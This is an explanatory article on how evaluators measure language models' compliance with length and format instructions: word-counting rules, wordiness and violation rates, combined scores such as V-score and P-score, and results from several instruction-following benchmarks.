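When the instruction sets no length limit, the evaluator has to choose one, such as a fixed number of words, a multiple of each reference's length, or a percentile of the reference lengths. Suppose a help desk's assistant answers ten questions, and an employee has written a reference answer to each. The 90th percentile of the reference lengths is 40 words, so nine of the ten references are no longer than that.

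| Words in reference | Words in output | Over 50 words | Over twice the reference | Over 40 words (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 5 | no | no | no |
| 5 | 9 | no | no | no |
| 8 | 30 | no | yes | no |
| 12 | 22 | no | no | no |
| 15 | 26 | no | no | no |
| 20 | 48 | no | yes | yes |
| 25 | 45 | no | no | yes |
| 40 | 55 | yes | no | yes |
| 60 | 70 | yes | no | yes |
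| **WR** | | **20%** | **30%** | **40%** |

The fixed number and the multiple flag no wordy outputs in common. The fixed number flags the outputs for the two questions that needed the longest answers, including one where the employee wrote 60 words and the model wrote 70. A fixed number makes sense when space is limited, as in a phone notification, but an evaluator who knows of such a limit should put it in the instruction.

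The percentile has the same bias but gives a useful baseline. About 10% of the references exceed it by definition, so a WR of 40% means the model exceeded it four times as often as the employee did. The percentile works best within one task whose answers are all of similar length.

The multiple adjusts to each question, which makes it the best of the three for a varied test set. It is too strict when the reference is very short. If the reference is "Yes", for example, "Yes, it does" counts as wordy. Adding a small allowance fixes this. With a threshold of twice the reference length plus ten words, only the 30-word answer is wordy, and WR is 10%.

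WR is also sensitive to the chosen multiple. Lowering the multiple from 2 to 1.5 would raise WR in this example from 30% to 80%, because several outputs are just under twice as long as their references. WR is therefore worth reporting at two or three thresholds. Padded references will also make padded outputs look normal.

### What counts as a word

Hyphenated words are not the only reason that word counts disagree. Take this item from a Markdown list:

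`- The **two-year** plan costs $1,299.`

| Counting rule | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces | `-` `The` `**two-year**` `plan` `costs` `$1,299.` | 6 |
| NLTK tokens without punctuation | `The` `two-year` `plan` `costs` `1,299` | 5 |
| Runs of letters or digits | `The` `two` `year` `plan` `costs` `1` `299` | 7 |
| Model tokens | pieces such as `two`, `-year`, `**` and `$` | about 13 |

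Under a limit of five words, this line passes only when counted with NLTK, a widely used Python library for processing language. NLTK doesn't always give the lowest count, because it splits "don't" into two tokens. Most people who ask for fifty words don't mean model tokens. Token counts also differ between models, so a limit in tokens is a different test for each one.

Differences between word counting rules matter most for short limits and text with a lot of markup. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), two word counters disagreed on eight of 800 outputs from each of two trained versions of a model. Before this training, a 32-billion-parameter model had exceeded the requested length range in 744 of 800 outputs, so the counting rule could not have been the main problem. Of the trained model's 253 outputs that ran past 40 words, 233 had finished a sentence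 between 30 and 40 words, where they could have stopped, and then continued.

### Violation rates and automatic losses

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, measures how often models exceed a stated word limit. The researchers added a maximum word count to 802 general prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares two answers. Each prompt's limit was the length of the shortest answer that three strong models had given without a limit. These limits were deliberately tight, so more generous ones would have produced lower violation rates.

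They also calculated a win rate against that shortest answer, which always obeys the limit. An answer that goes over the limit loses automatically; otherwise, the judge compares the two answers without seeing the limit. The last column below is calculated by dividing the win rate by the share of answers within the limit.

| Model | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate among answers within the limit |
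|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |

Llama has the highest win rate mostly because it obeyed the limit more often. When GPT-4 Turbo obeyed it, the judge preferred its answer 58% of the time, compared with 43% for Llama. This comparison is rough because the models may have complied on different prompts. The difference matters when choosing between the two, since software can request a shorter answer but can't easily improve a weak one. The combined win rate doesn't show this difference, so it should be reported with the violation rate, as it is in the paper.

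Automatically counting an over-limit answer as a loss is fair if the answer goes into a text field that rejects anything over the limit. It is too severe if a person will read the answer, because one extra word is penalized as much as ten times the allowed length.

### The size and direction of a miss

A violation rate records whether each output missed, but not by how much or in which direction. Two averages restore this information when the instruction sets a target length:

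mean absolute error = average of |output length − target|

mean signed error = average of (output length − target)

Suppose an instruction asks for exactly 100 words and each of three models writes four answers.

| Model | Answer lengths | Violation rate | Mean absolute error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101, 102, 103, 104 | 100% | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| B | 50, 100, 100, 150 | 50% | 25 | 0 |
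| C | 40, 100, 100, 100 | 25% | 15 | −15 |

Model A has the highest violation rate, although few readers would notice its errors. Model B's signed error is zero because its short answer and its long one cancel out, so evaluators should never report signed error alone. For an upper limit such as "at most 100 words", a shorter answer is not an error, so the evaluator should average only the excess, counting compliant outputs as zero.

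A compromise is to accept small misses. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the share of outputs within ten words or tokens of the target, along with the mean absolute error. One measure can improve while the other worsens. When they changed how a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote summaries, the share within ten tokens rose from 11.9% to 21.4%, but the average miss grew slightly, from 58.2 to 61.3 tokens. The summaries outside the ten-token range must therefore have missed by more, on average, than before.

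Errors in words are hard to compare across different targets, since a miss of ten words is serious for a 16-word answer and trivial for one of 8,192. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, therefore divide the signed error by the target and call the result the length deviation, LD. They then convert it to a score out of 100, which for exact targets is

score = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the output is too short

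score = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if it is too long or exactly right

Zhang and colleagues score an output 37 if it is 20% too short and 67 if it is 20% too long. They penalise long outputs less because a user can delete the excess. That is reasonable for essays but backwards for a field with a hard limit, where only the shorter output fits.

### How well models keep to a length

LIFEBench combines 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). It sets each length as an exact target, a maximum and a minimum, which makes 10,800 prompts. Of the 26 models tested in 2025, 23 scored below 60 on exact targets. The best, o3-mini, scored 75.4 and missed the target length by 13% on average. At 4,096 words and above, no model consistently scored over 40.

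On "at most" prompts, 19 of the 26 models scored above 90, but the average includes limits of several thousand words, which an answer of ordinary length can't exceed. An evaluator should use limits close to the length a model would write anyway, and report the results for each limit separately. Changing the unit makes results hard to compare with earlier ones. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses the same tasks with limits in tokens and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the original ones.

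Newer models can still often break length limits when working with long documents. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models packets of ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and asked for a planning brief of at most 3,000 words. Of the 660 briefs, 289 (44%) exceeded the limit, though seven models never did.

| Model | Briefs over 3,000 words | Mean length | Longest |
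|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 | 2,504 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23 of 30 | 3,315 | 4,429 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23 of 30 | 4,701 | 8,141 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 | 7,069 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 | 6,940 |

Muse Spark and DeepSeek both have a violation rate of 77%, but Muse Spark's average brief was about 10% over the limit and DeepSeek's was 57% over. An editor could trim Muse Spark's brief without much trouble but would probably have to rewrite DeepSeek's. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cut every brief at 3,000 words before grading it, so a brief that ran over was graded without its ending instead of automatically losing the comparison.

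A violation rate of zero is also stronger evidence of instruction following for some models than for others. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded the limit, but its briefs averaged 7,084 words without one, so the instruction clearly changed what it wrote. Gemini 3.1 Pro never exceeded the limit either, but it averaged fewer than 1,800 words even without one, so its zero rate is weak evidence that it follows length instructions.

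Unfinished outputs can lower the rate too. Claude Fable 5.1 went over 3,000 words in 39 of 50 briefs, or 78%, but a content filter stopped nine of the 50 in mid-sentence. If none of those nine had passed 3,000 words, the model went over in 39 of the 41 briefs it finished, or 95%. The evaluator should count cut-off outputs separately and set the software's maximum output length well above the limit in the instruction.

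Models keep to length limits better when the answers are short. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models about contested topics such as capital punishment, with limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words. At each limit, every model's average length was below the limit. Some individual answers could still be too long when the average is 48 words and the limit is 50.

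In their most surprising result, a 1,000-word limit made every model write 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as it did with no limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote longer planning briefs when it had a limit. The models seem to treat a generous limit partly as a target, so adding one to shorten answers may make them longer.

For exact length targets, *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) reports average misses of 7.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 8.1% for GPT-5 mini and 11.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures somewhat understate the models' errors, because the system asked for another attempt when the length was wrong, and passages averaged about two attempts each.

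### Whether models can track their own length

Models may miss these limits because they can't accurately estimate how much they have written. Xiao and colleagues tested this with three small open models. They had each model summarize government reports at target lengths of 100 to 400 tokens, then gave it back its own summaries and had it estimate their lengths. As the summaries got longer, both the estimates and the models' control of length became less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B counted words more accurately than tokens, and it also kept closer to word limits than to token limits.

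That is only a correlation, but a second experiment strengthens the explanation. Xiao and colleagues paused the model at the end of each sentence and inserted the true count so far. With a target in words, Qwen3-8B's average miss on the government reports fell from 61 words to 21, while the judge's quality score hardly changed (4.95 without the counts and 4.93 with them). The remaining error suggests that, besides knowing the count, a model must plan how much to say in the space left.

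Training can also help. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a higher reward the closer it comes to the requested length, and also trains it to count the words in its own earlier outputs. Across four small models, scores on length benchmarks rose by about 21 points on average, while scores on tests of general ability fell by 1.45 points. Neither experiment covered the largest commercial models, which may count better or check their drafts while reasoning.

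An evaluator should not rely on a model's own word count. When Zhang and colleagues asked the LIFEBench models how many words they had written, the models tended to underestimate the length of answers that were too long and overestimate the length of answers that were too short. GLM-4-9B-Chat repeated the number in the instruction, even when its answer was far from that length.

### Needless length when no limit is stated

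Without a limit, many models write far more than a person would. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compares critiques of images by people and by seven models. The human critiques averaged 54 words. When the prompt gave no length, the models' averages ranged from 240 to 397 words across models and prompts. When the prompt set a length of 30 to 60 words, the averages fell to between 48 and 118. Much of the wordiness therefore came from the missing instruction, so a high WR on such a task may be a reason to add a limit before trying another model.

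A stricter test is to compare each answer with the shortest one that would do. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply: unclear messages that call for a request to clarify, simple factual questions, and requests for a single line of code. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, such as "Jupiter" for a question about the largest planet, and measured

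excess = max(0, characters in output − characters in minimal answer)

Each model's score is the average of its median excess length on the three kinds of prompt, ignoring Markdown symbols. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest score of the 76 models, at about 23 characters, compared with 87 for GPT-5.2. Newer models were slightly wordier overall, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation between models.

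The overall figure also doesn't show where a model is wordy. GPT-5.2 added 190 characters to a typical reply to an unclear message, but only 21 to a line of code. Medians don't reveal occasional very long answers either, so WR is useful alongside them. An evaluator can count the outputs that exceed the minimal answer by, say, 100 characters.

Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct, because they chose questions that almost any model could answer. Skipping this check would be a mistake on harder questions, because an empty output has no excess length. They cite earlier research in which wordy answers were less accurate on average than concise ones, so it makes sense to score accuracy separately for outputs above and below the threshold.

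Writing a minimal answer for every prompt takes time, and people may not agree on one for an open-ended question. *ConCISE* (2025) avoids the need for reference answers by having a language model summarise the answer and remove words from it. The more the answer can shrink without losing meaning, the less concise it was. This detects repetition and filler, but not extra facts that nobody asked for. A paragraph on Jupiter's mass, diameter and storms might be hard to compress without losing information, but is far too long for someone who only wanted the planet's name.

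## Combining the rates and reading them beside task quality

An evaluator who has measured all three rates may still want one number, for example to rank twenty models or to follow one model through its training. He and colleagues take the average:

V-score = (WFR + OOS + WR) ÷ 3

A lower V-score is better. The P-score reported alongside it, for which higher is better, averages six measures of task quality: accuracy, F1, list matching, ROUGE, BLEU (a word-overlap score from machine translation) and a rating by a GPT model. Each task uses whichever of the six its annotators chose.

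### Several totals for the same outputs

Suppose model A writes 100 answers. Forty of the instructions contain a format rule, 50 contain a scope rule, and the wordiness threshold applies to all 100. None of the format rules sets a length, so no answer is counted twice for being long. Six answers have the wrong format, two are out of scope and five are wordy. WFR is therefore 6/40, or 15%, OOS is 2/50, or 4%, and WR is 5/100, or 5%, which gives a V-score of 8.0.

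The evaluator could also pool the checks. There were 40 + 50 + 100 = 190 of them, and 13 failed, or 6.8%.

A third total is the share of answers with at least one violation. It is 13% if every violation falls in a different answer, but only 6% if the out-of-scope and wordy answers are all among the six with the wrong format. The three rates don't show how much the violations overlap, so the evaluator has to save the verdicts for each answer.

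Suppose model B gets the same instructions and makes no format errors, but 20 of its answers are wordy. An employee needs two minutes to fix a broken format, one minute to replace an illegal label and six seconds to trim a wordy answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| WFR | 15% | 0% |
| OOS | 4% | 4% |
| WR | 5% | 20% |
| V-score | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Failed checks, pooled | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| Answers with any violation | 6–13% | 20–22% |
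| Repair time | 14.5 minutes | 4 minutes |

The models tie on V-score. A is better on the next two totals, and B is much cheaper to repair.

V-score is useful for comparing models on a fixed test set when nobody knows how serious each kind of violation is. It gives the three kinds equal weight, however many answers each rule applies to, so one more format error would add 0.83 to model A's V-score, and one more wordy answer only 0.33. Equal weighting also keeps the score from falling just because easy questions are added. If the company added 100 open-ended questions and model A gave wordy answers to five of them, its V-score would still be 8.0, while the pooled rate would fall to 6.2%.

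A V-score of 8.0 doesn't mean that 8% of answers or checks failed. The pooled rate is the share of checks that failed, which is useful if every violation takes about the same work to fix. The share of answers with at least one violation is the right figure for estimating how many answers will need attention.

When it is known how much each type of violation matters, a weighted total is better than any of these. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, suggests a weighted pass rate whose weights reflect the priorities of a real deployment, and recommends setting them before comparing systems. Setting them first matters because either model A or model B could score higher, depending on the weights.

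If no instruction in a test set states a format rule, WFR has no value, and the evaluator should average the other two rates. For model A, that average is 4.5. Entering zero for WFR would give 3.0, which would credit the model with following format rules it was never given.

### What training on one task at a time did to both scores

He et al. used the two scores to study what a model loses in continual instruction tuning. They held out 40 of their 128 English tasks and seven of their 20 Chinese tasks for testing. They used two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, Llama 2 Chat for English and Baichuan-Vicuna for Chinese. In the hardest setting, each model trained on the remaining tasks one at a time.

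The paper's own method, KPIG (key-part information gain), is meant to keep the model sensitive to the parts of an instruction that shape the answer. GPT-4 marks these key parts and writes varied versions of each instruction. Before training on a new task, KPIG hides the key parts in a sample of old examples and calculates how much information they contribute to the right answer. It then replays examples from the tasks where they contribute least, since the model is probably not fully using those instructions. A penalty during training also limits how far the model drifts from its previous version when the key parts are hidden.

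These are the results on the held-out English tasks:

| Model | P-score | V-score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without further training | 43.8 | 1.5 |
| Trained on one task at a time | 25.9 | 24.1 |
| Trained on all tasks together | 41.4 | 4.2 |
| KPIG, one task at a time | 42.5 | 1.7 |

On tasks the model had not trained on, plain sequential training badly damaged both the P-score and the V-score, and KPIG prevented nearly all of that damage. None of the training improved on the original model, which still has the best results on both scores.

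The gap between 1.5 and 1.7 is tiny. The held-out English tasks include 500 outputs with a format rule and 2,500 with a scope rule, so three extra format errors or 15 extra scope errors would produce it. A rise to 24.1 is much larger and means that the three rates add up to 72.3 points. Each rate could be 24.1%, which would suggest a general loss of instruction following. Or one could be 72.3% and the others zero, which might reflect a single habit carried over from the last few tasks.

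The held-out figures probably make all the models look somewhat better at following instructions than they are. He and colleagues added two worked examples to each prompt for these tasks, and an example shows the required format as clearly as the instruction does. This may be why the original model's V-score was 5.3 on the tasks used for training but only 1.5 on the held-out ones, though the difference in tasks may also contribute.

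KPIG also had an advantage in tuning. He and colleagues chose its settings to maximise the average P-score on the seen and held-out tasks, while for rival methods they prioritised the settings in the original papers. Raising the weight of KPIG's drift penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 increased held-out P-score from 37.1 to 44.0 but lowered P-score on seen tasks from 54.7 to 47.6. The gap between KPIG and plain sequential training is far too large for tuning to explain, but small leads over other methods deserve less trust.

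### Where quality and violations part

The Chinese tasks show most clearly why the two scores belong side by side. These results are for the 13 tasks that the models trained on:

| Model | P-score | V-score |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Vicuna without further training | 28.9 | 10.8 |
| Trained on all tasks together | 60.0 | 9.7 |
| DynaInst, one task at a time | 53.2 | 9.1 |
| KPIG, one task at a time | 54.1 | 4.8 |

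DynaInst and KPIG differ by 0.9 in P-score, a gap that chance could produce on 6,500 test outputs, so quality alone gives no reason to prefer either. But KPIG's V-score is little more than half of DynaInst's. If a single rate accounted for the whole gap, it would have to be 12.9 points lower for KPIG. If that were the format rate, KPIG would produce about 580 fewer outputs with a broken format. A difference that large could easily decide the choice for software that reads JSON, which five of these 13 tasks require.

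Training on all the tasks together more than doubled P-score, from 28.9 to 60.0, but hardly changed V-score. The model's task quality improved greatly, but on average it became almost no better at obeying the tasks' rules. Its P-score was 5.9 points higher than KPIG's, but its V-score was twice as high.

He and colleagues point out that most methods had much higher V-scores on the Chinese tasks than on the English ones, and infer that half-listening may be more likely in a specialised domain. One reason to doubt this is that, in the table, the Chinese model already had a V-score of 10.8 before any of this training, and 13.5 on the held-out tasks, so much of the difference between the languages predates the training. The base models also differ, and the Chinese tasks require JSON and other structures far more often.

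A smaller divergence appears when He and colleagues remove one component of KPIG at a time (an ablation) on the English tasks.

| Version | Seen: P-score | Seen: V-score | Held-out: P-score | Held-out: V-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full KPIG | 52.2 | 3.5 | 42.5 | 1.7 |
| No varied instructions | 52.5 | 4.1 | 41.6 | 3.2 |
| No hiding of key parts | 48.3 | 4.9 | 41.2 | 3.6 |
| No drift penalty | 52.9 | 4.7 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
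| No adjustment of temperature | 51.7 | 4.4 | 40.9 | 4.0 |

On the seen tasks, the version without the drift penalty has the best P-score, 52.9, but its V-score of 4.7 is worse than the full method's 3.5. This is consistent with the penalty's purpose, since a model that can drift freely can fit its training tasks more closely. The differences are small, though, and a second training run might reverse them.

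On the held-out tasks, the five versions rank in the same order by P-score and by V-score. Some of this agreement is built into the measures. Accuracy is the quality measure for 24 of the 40 held-out English tasks, and 23 of those also have a scope rule. An answer outside the permitted labels normally counts as wrong, so it worsens both scores. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that following rules and doing the task well go together.

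Another sequential method, *InsCL* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), chooses which old examples to replay according to how similar the tasks are. On seen tasks it scored slightly higher than KPIG on quality (P-score), and He and colleagues suggest that the number of replayed examples may be the reason. InsCL could replay up to 200 at a time, while KPIG replayed 100 on the English tasks. He and colleagues still rate KPIG best on V-score.

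### What the published scores leave open

The results tables in *Don't Half-listen* give only the averaged V-score, so a reader can't tell whether KPIG mainly fixed formats, labels or length. The paper's examples of illegal categories and lower-case labels show this for two tasks, but not for the other 146. The tables also have no confidence intervals. When He and colleagues changed only the wording of one task's instruction, its V-score ranged from 3 to 15, which suggests that differences of a point or two on a few tasks mean little.

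A more basic gap is that the tables contain no ROUGE-L scores for the outputs behind each V-score, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ROUGE misses a violation. P-score can't substitute for those scores, because ROUGE is the quality measure for only seven of the 40 held-out English tasks and none of the seven Chinese ones. Of those seven English tasks, only two have a format rule (story titles of at most three words, and sentences joined by a fixed "causes" marker), and none has a scope rule.

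P-score is hard to interpret because its parts cover such different numbers of tasks. No held-out English task uses BLEU, and only one, on extracting drug names, uses F1. If the five remaining measures had equal weight, that one task would count as much as all 24 accuracy tasks together. Averaging over tasks instead would reduce its share from a fifth to a fortieth. Anyone who uses a P-score should state which average it is and publish the separate measures.

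An evaluator can measure how often outputs with violations still receive high ROUGE-L scores by saving each output's score and checker result, then counting the violations among the high-scoring outputs. He et al. could have done this with their existing outputs, at least for tasks where the reference was a sentence or a list.

### Counting constraints or counting answers

Most instruction-following benchmarks count either the constraints a model satisfies or the prompts on which it satisfies all of them, whereas V-score groups rules by kind. IFEval reports both: instruction-level accuracy for constraints and prompt-level accuracy for prompts. *ScopeIF* (2026) uses the same definitions when it runs IFEval.

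A third option is to calculate the share of constraints satisfied for each prompt and then average the shares. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) calls this the soft success rate and contrasts it with a hard success rate, which requires every constraint to pass. ScopeIF uses the same average on its own test set and calls it the constraint success rate. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) calls it prompt-level accuracy, but IFEval uses that name for the all-or-nothing measure.

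The results can differ widely. Suppose a test has three prompts, two with one constraint each and one with eight. The model satisfies both single constraints and six of the eight.

| Calculation | Result | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied constraints ÷ all constraints | 80% | instruction-level accuracy |
| Average of each prompt's share | 92% | soft success rate, constraint success rate |
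| Prompts with every constraint satisfied ÷ all prompts | 67% | hard success rate, IFEval's prompt-level accuracy |

The choice between the first two rows may not matter much for ranking models. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) checks answers to questions about office documents against lists of assertions. Averaging by question instead of pooling the assertions raised the scores of all three models by about three points and left their order unchanged. Scores rose because the models did better on questions with fewer assertions.

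Counting constraints individually shows what needs repair, and Bonás and colleagues use their instruction-level figures to see which types of constraint cause the most trouble. The all-or-nothing figure is closer to what a user of strict software experiences, since such software rejects a JSON object that has the right keys but an illegal label. MDP-GRPO makes the same point about outputs that have to fit a template. Bonás and colleagues extend this standard to whole conversations, counting one as successful only if every turn satisfies every constraint that applies.

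An all-or-nothing figure depends heavily on how many constraints each prompt contains. If a model satisfies each constraint 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it satisfies every constraint on 86% of prompts with three constraints and 60% of prompts with ten. Evaluators should therefore compare such figures only between models tested on the same prompts.

Scoring the complete checklist as pass or fail can also penalize a correct decision. Some of ANCHOR's instructions say which of two requirements takes priority when they conflict. An agent that correctly sacrifices the lower-priority requirement passes the check on priorities but fails the sacrificed requirement, and so fails the complete checklist. *ANCHOR* acknowledges that its strictest measure therefore tests literal compliance.

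### Three format rules in every instruction

One way to avoid the problem of varying numbers of constraints is to put the same number in every prompt. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 5,000 instructions, drawn from 910 questions, with exactly three format constraints each, such as using headings, avoiding bullet lists or ending without an offer of further help. An answer passes only if it satisfies all three, and the share of answers that pass is the three-constraint pass rate (TCPR).

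Across ten models, TCPR ranged from 51.8% for Qwen3.5 9B to 82.8% for Kimi K3, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 82.0%. Gao and colleagues had discarded the instructions that were easiest for these models, so the rates are lower than they would be on ordinary requests.

The detailed results for Qwen3.6 27B show how far an average over constraints can be from the share of usable answers. Going by the reported pass rates, the model satisfied about 86% of the individual constraints, a violation rate of roughly 14%. But it satisfied all three constraints in only 64.4% of its answers, so more than a third of the answers violated at least one.

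Some of that failure came from having to satisfy the constraints together. Gao and colleagues also tested each constraint in a separate prompt. The product of the three pass rates was 70.5%, six points higher than the share of answers that met all three constraints together. Multiplying separately measured pass rates would therefore overestimate how often answers satisfy every constraint, at least for this model.

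As with generous word limits, a pass means little if the model would have behaved that way anyway. A model that never writes bullet lists, for example, will always obey a ban on them. Gao and colleagues therefore collected each model's answer to the same question without format instructions and identified the constraints that this answer broke. For their second measure, the correction rate, they count a constraint as corrected only if the model obeys it in every version of the instruction where it appears. They then repeat the test for pairs and triples of constraints and average the three results.

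In their worked example, a model normally answers with a bullet list and no headings, and closes by inviting the user to ask more. It gets three instructions and fails only once, when it leaves out the headings that the second one asks for. TCPR is 67%, because two of the three answers satisfy everything. The correction rate is only 28%, because that one failure makes every pair and triple that includes headings fail.

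The two measures can also rank models differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than Qwen3.6 27B on TCPR (66.4% versus 65.5%) but lower on correction (44.8% versus 47.8%). The correction rates are harder to compare, however, because the models have different habits and so different constraints to correct.

These figures come from LLM judges because a program can't easily recognise an offer of further help. The two judges disagreed on 12.3% of the verdicts. Gao and colleagues reviewed about a third of the disagreements by hand and used the results to estimate the rest. They did not review the cases where the judges agreed, so if both judges tend to overlook the same violations, the published rates are too high.

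ReFormBench does not check content. When Gao and colleagues told Qwen3.5 9B to list the constraints, plan a minimal structure, leave out anything unrequested and check its answer, TCPR rose from 52.8% to 65.2%. But this prompt also encourages the model to write less, and TCPR would not fall if the answers lost useful content.

### Crediting only compliant answers

Quality and compliance can also go into one score. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ISA-BENCH*, tested nine models that take spoken or other audio input on tasks such as transcription, translation and recognising emotions. If an output has the required format, it gets its normal quality score. If not, it gets the score of an empty output:

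credited score = average of (quality of the output if it has the right format, quality of an empty output otherwise)

ROUGE gives an empty output a score of 0, and the credited average gives the same score to an output that violates the instruction. If 100 outputs each have a ROUGE-L of 0.90 but 15 of them lack the braces that the instruction requires, the ordinary average is 0.90 and the credited average is 0.765. If the checker is sound, the credited average accounts for one of the main problems that ROUGE misses, and it takes very little work to compute.

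Li and colleagues report the share of compliant outputs next to the credited score. Both are needed because a model that understands the audio but adds a stray sentence may get the same credited score as one that follows the format but mishears the words. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled most instructions well but failed when they required JSON. Even the best models scored only about half the maximum on an overall measure of robustness, and according to a footnote, repairing Gemini's JSON would raise its score to 80. A company willing to repair the JSON would choose differently from one that looked only at the credited scores.

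Treating a bad output as empty can occasionally improve its score. In transcription, the word error rate divides the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words in the reference. An empty transcript has an error rate of 100%. If the speaker said five words and the model transcribed them correctly but added ten more, the error rate would be 200%, so counting the output as empty would halve it.

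The two kinds of failure are also hard to separate in this task. Li and colleagues use high error rates and three or more added words as signs that a model is chatting instead of transcribing. These thresholds catch outputs that a search for a fixed phrase would miss, but they can misclassify a very poor transcript as a failure to follow instructions.

Li and colleagues then trained one of the models, Qwen2-Audio, on varied instructions. Its compliance rose by about 9% on instructions with changed wording and by 56% on those with a changed output format, and roughly doubled on combined tasks. But in some cases it lost earlier abilities, and either repeated a few responses similar to its training examples or refused to answer. The compliance rates alone would have made this training look like a clear success.

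### Keeping the two verdicts together

A score that combines quality and compliance works only if the evaluator checks both. Tripathi and colleagues, for example, define a correct response as one that is accurate and follows all instructions. They classed 88% of GPT-5's responses as correct. If none of those responses had violations, all 660 of its violations would be in the other 72, about nine in each. It is much more likely that the quality judge missed violations counted in the other assessment.

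*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) classifies each answered run as violated, correct, or "clean but not correct", which means the agent broke no rule but did not achieve the goal. It reports the number of unanswered runs separately.

For output constraints it is worth splitting the violations as well:

| | Right content | Wrong content |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every rule | 68 | 17 |
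| Breaks a rule | 12 | 3 |

Here 80 of 100 answers have the right content and 85 follow every rule. Those two totals alone only show that between 65 and 80 answers do both. The table shows that 68 do, and that better formatting could raise that number by at most 12. To fill in the table, the evaluator needs a yes-or-no verdict on each answer's content. Accuracy scoring already provides one, but with ROUGE someone has to choose a cut-off or read the answers.

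## How wording and sampling change a violation rate

Rewording an instruction can change a model's violation rate a good deal, even when the rule stays the same. He et al. tested this by training a model on their dialogue task with the labels "User" and "Agent", then giving it six instructions it had not seen.

| Instruction | Extra content | P-score | V-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a note that users may also cancel events | 68 | 4 |
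| 2 | none | 67 | 14 |
| 3 | none | 68 | 8 |
| 4 | none | 70 | 3 |
| 5 | none | 72 | 3 |
| 6 | a demand for supporting analysis | 66 | 15 |

P-score, which on this task is simply accuracy, varied much less than V-score.

The sixth instruction is not a pure paraphrase because it also asks for analysis. A model that complies will write more than just the label, so some of the answers recorded as violations may have followed the instruction. But the second instruction asks for nothing extra and still scored 14. It differs from the fifth, which scored 3, mainly in details such as "survey the event plan" instead of "verify the schedule".

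All six V-scores are whole numbers and the task had 100 test items, so each score is probably a single rate, such as 14 violations in 100 outputs. If so, the gap between 14 and 3 is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gap between 8 and 3 could be.

### The same word count in different sentences

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording more carefully. Their test suite, WISE, has 100 short factual or explanatory requests, each with a target of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They varied only the sentence that states the target. They tested up to thirteen models from seven companies, collected three outputs for each prompt, and used a program to count the words in the whole output.

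The table gives the results for nine models on four wordings, with Claude Opus 4.8 also shown separately.

| Wording | Nine models | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% | 80.7% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% | 64.3% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% | 83.0% |

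These are compliance rates, so the violation rate is 45.1% for the plain wording and 66.2% for the "avoid" wording. The third row should worry evaluators most, because its wording is ordinary and compliance was still 18 points lower than with the plain wording. The "avoid" wording was worst on average but best for Opus, so an evaluator can't fix the problem by banning one kind of phrase.

Misunderstanding by readers doesn't explain the differences either. Five people judged whether various wordings required exactly N words. All five agreed that both the plain wording and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" did, yet in a separate panel of eleven models, compliance was 12.2 points lower with the second wording than with the plain one.

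The results differed for other rules. When six models had to use a keyword exactly once, compliance fell from 77.4% with a plain instruction to 44.3% with an "avoid" instruction, mostly because models left the word out. When the rule was a length of 8 to 12 words, compliance fell less, from 89.4% to 80.6%. On a strict JSON test, compliance rose from 13.1% with the plain wording to 20.6% with the "avoid" wording, but GPT-4o mini accounts for essentially all of that gain. Its compliance rose from 7% to 55%, while three of the other five models stayed at or near zero.

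The absolute figures probably understate what current assistants can do. GPT-5.5, for example, ran with reasoning switched off, so it could not check a draft's length before answering.

### Mean, worst form and gap

Zhan and colleagues recommend three summary measures for a set of wordings:

mean compliance = average of the compliance rates for all the wordings

worst-form compliance = the lowest of those rates

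wording gap = highest rate − lowest rate

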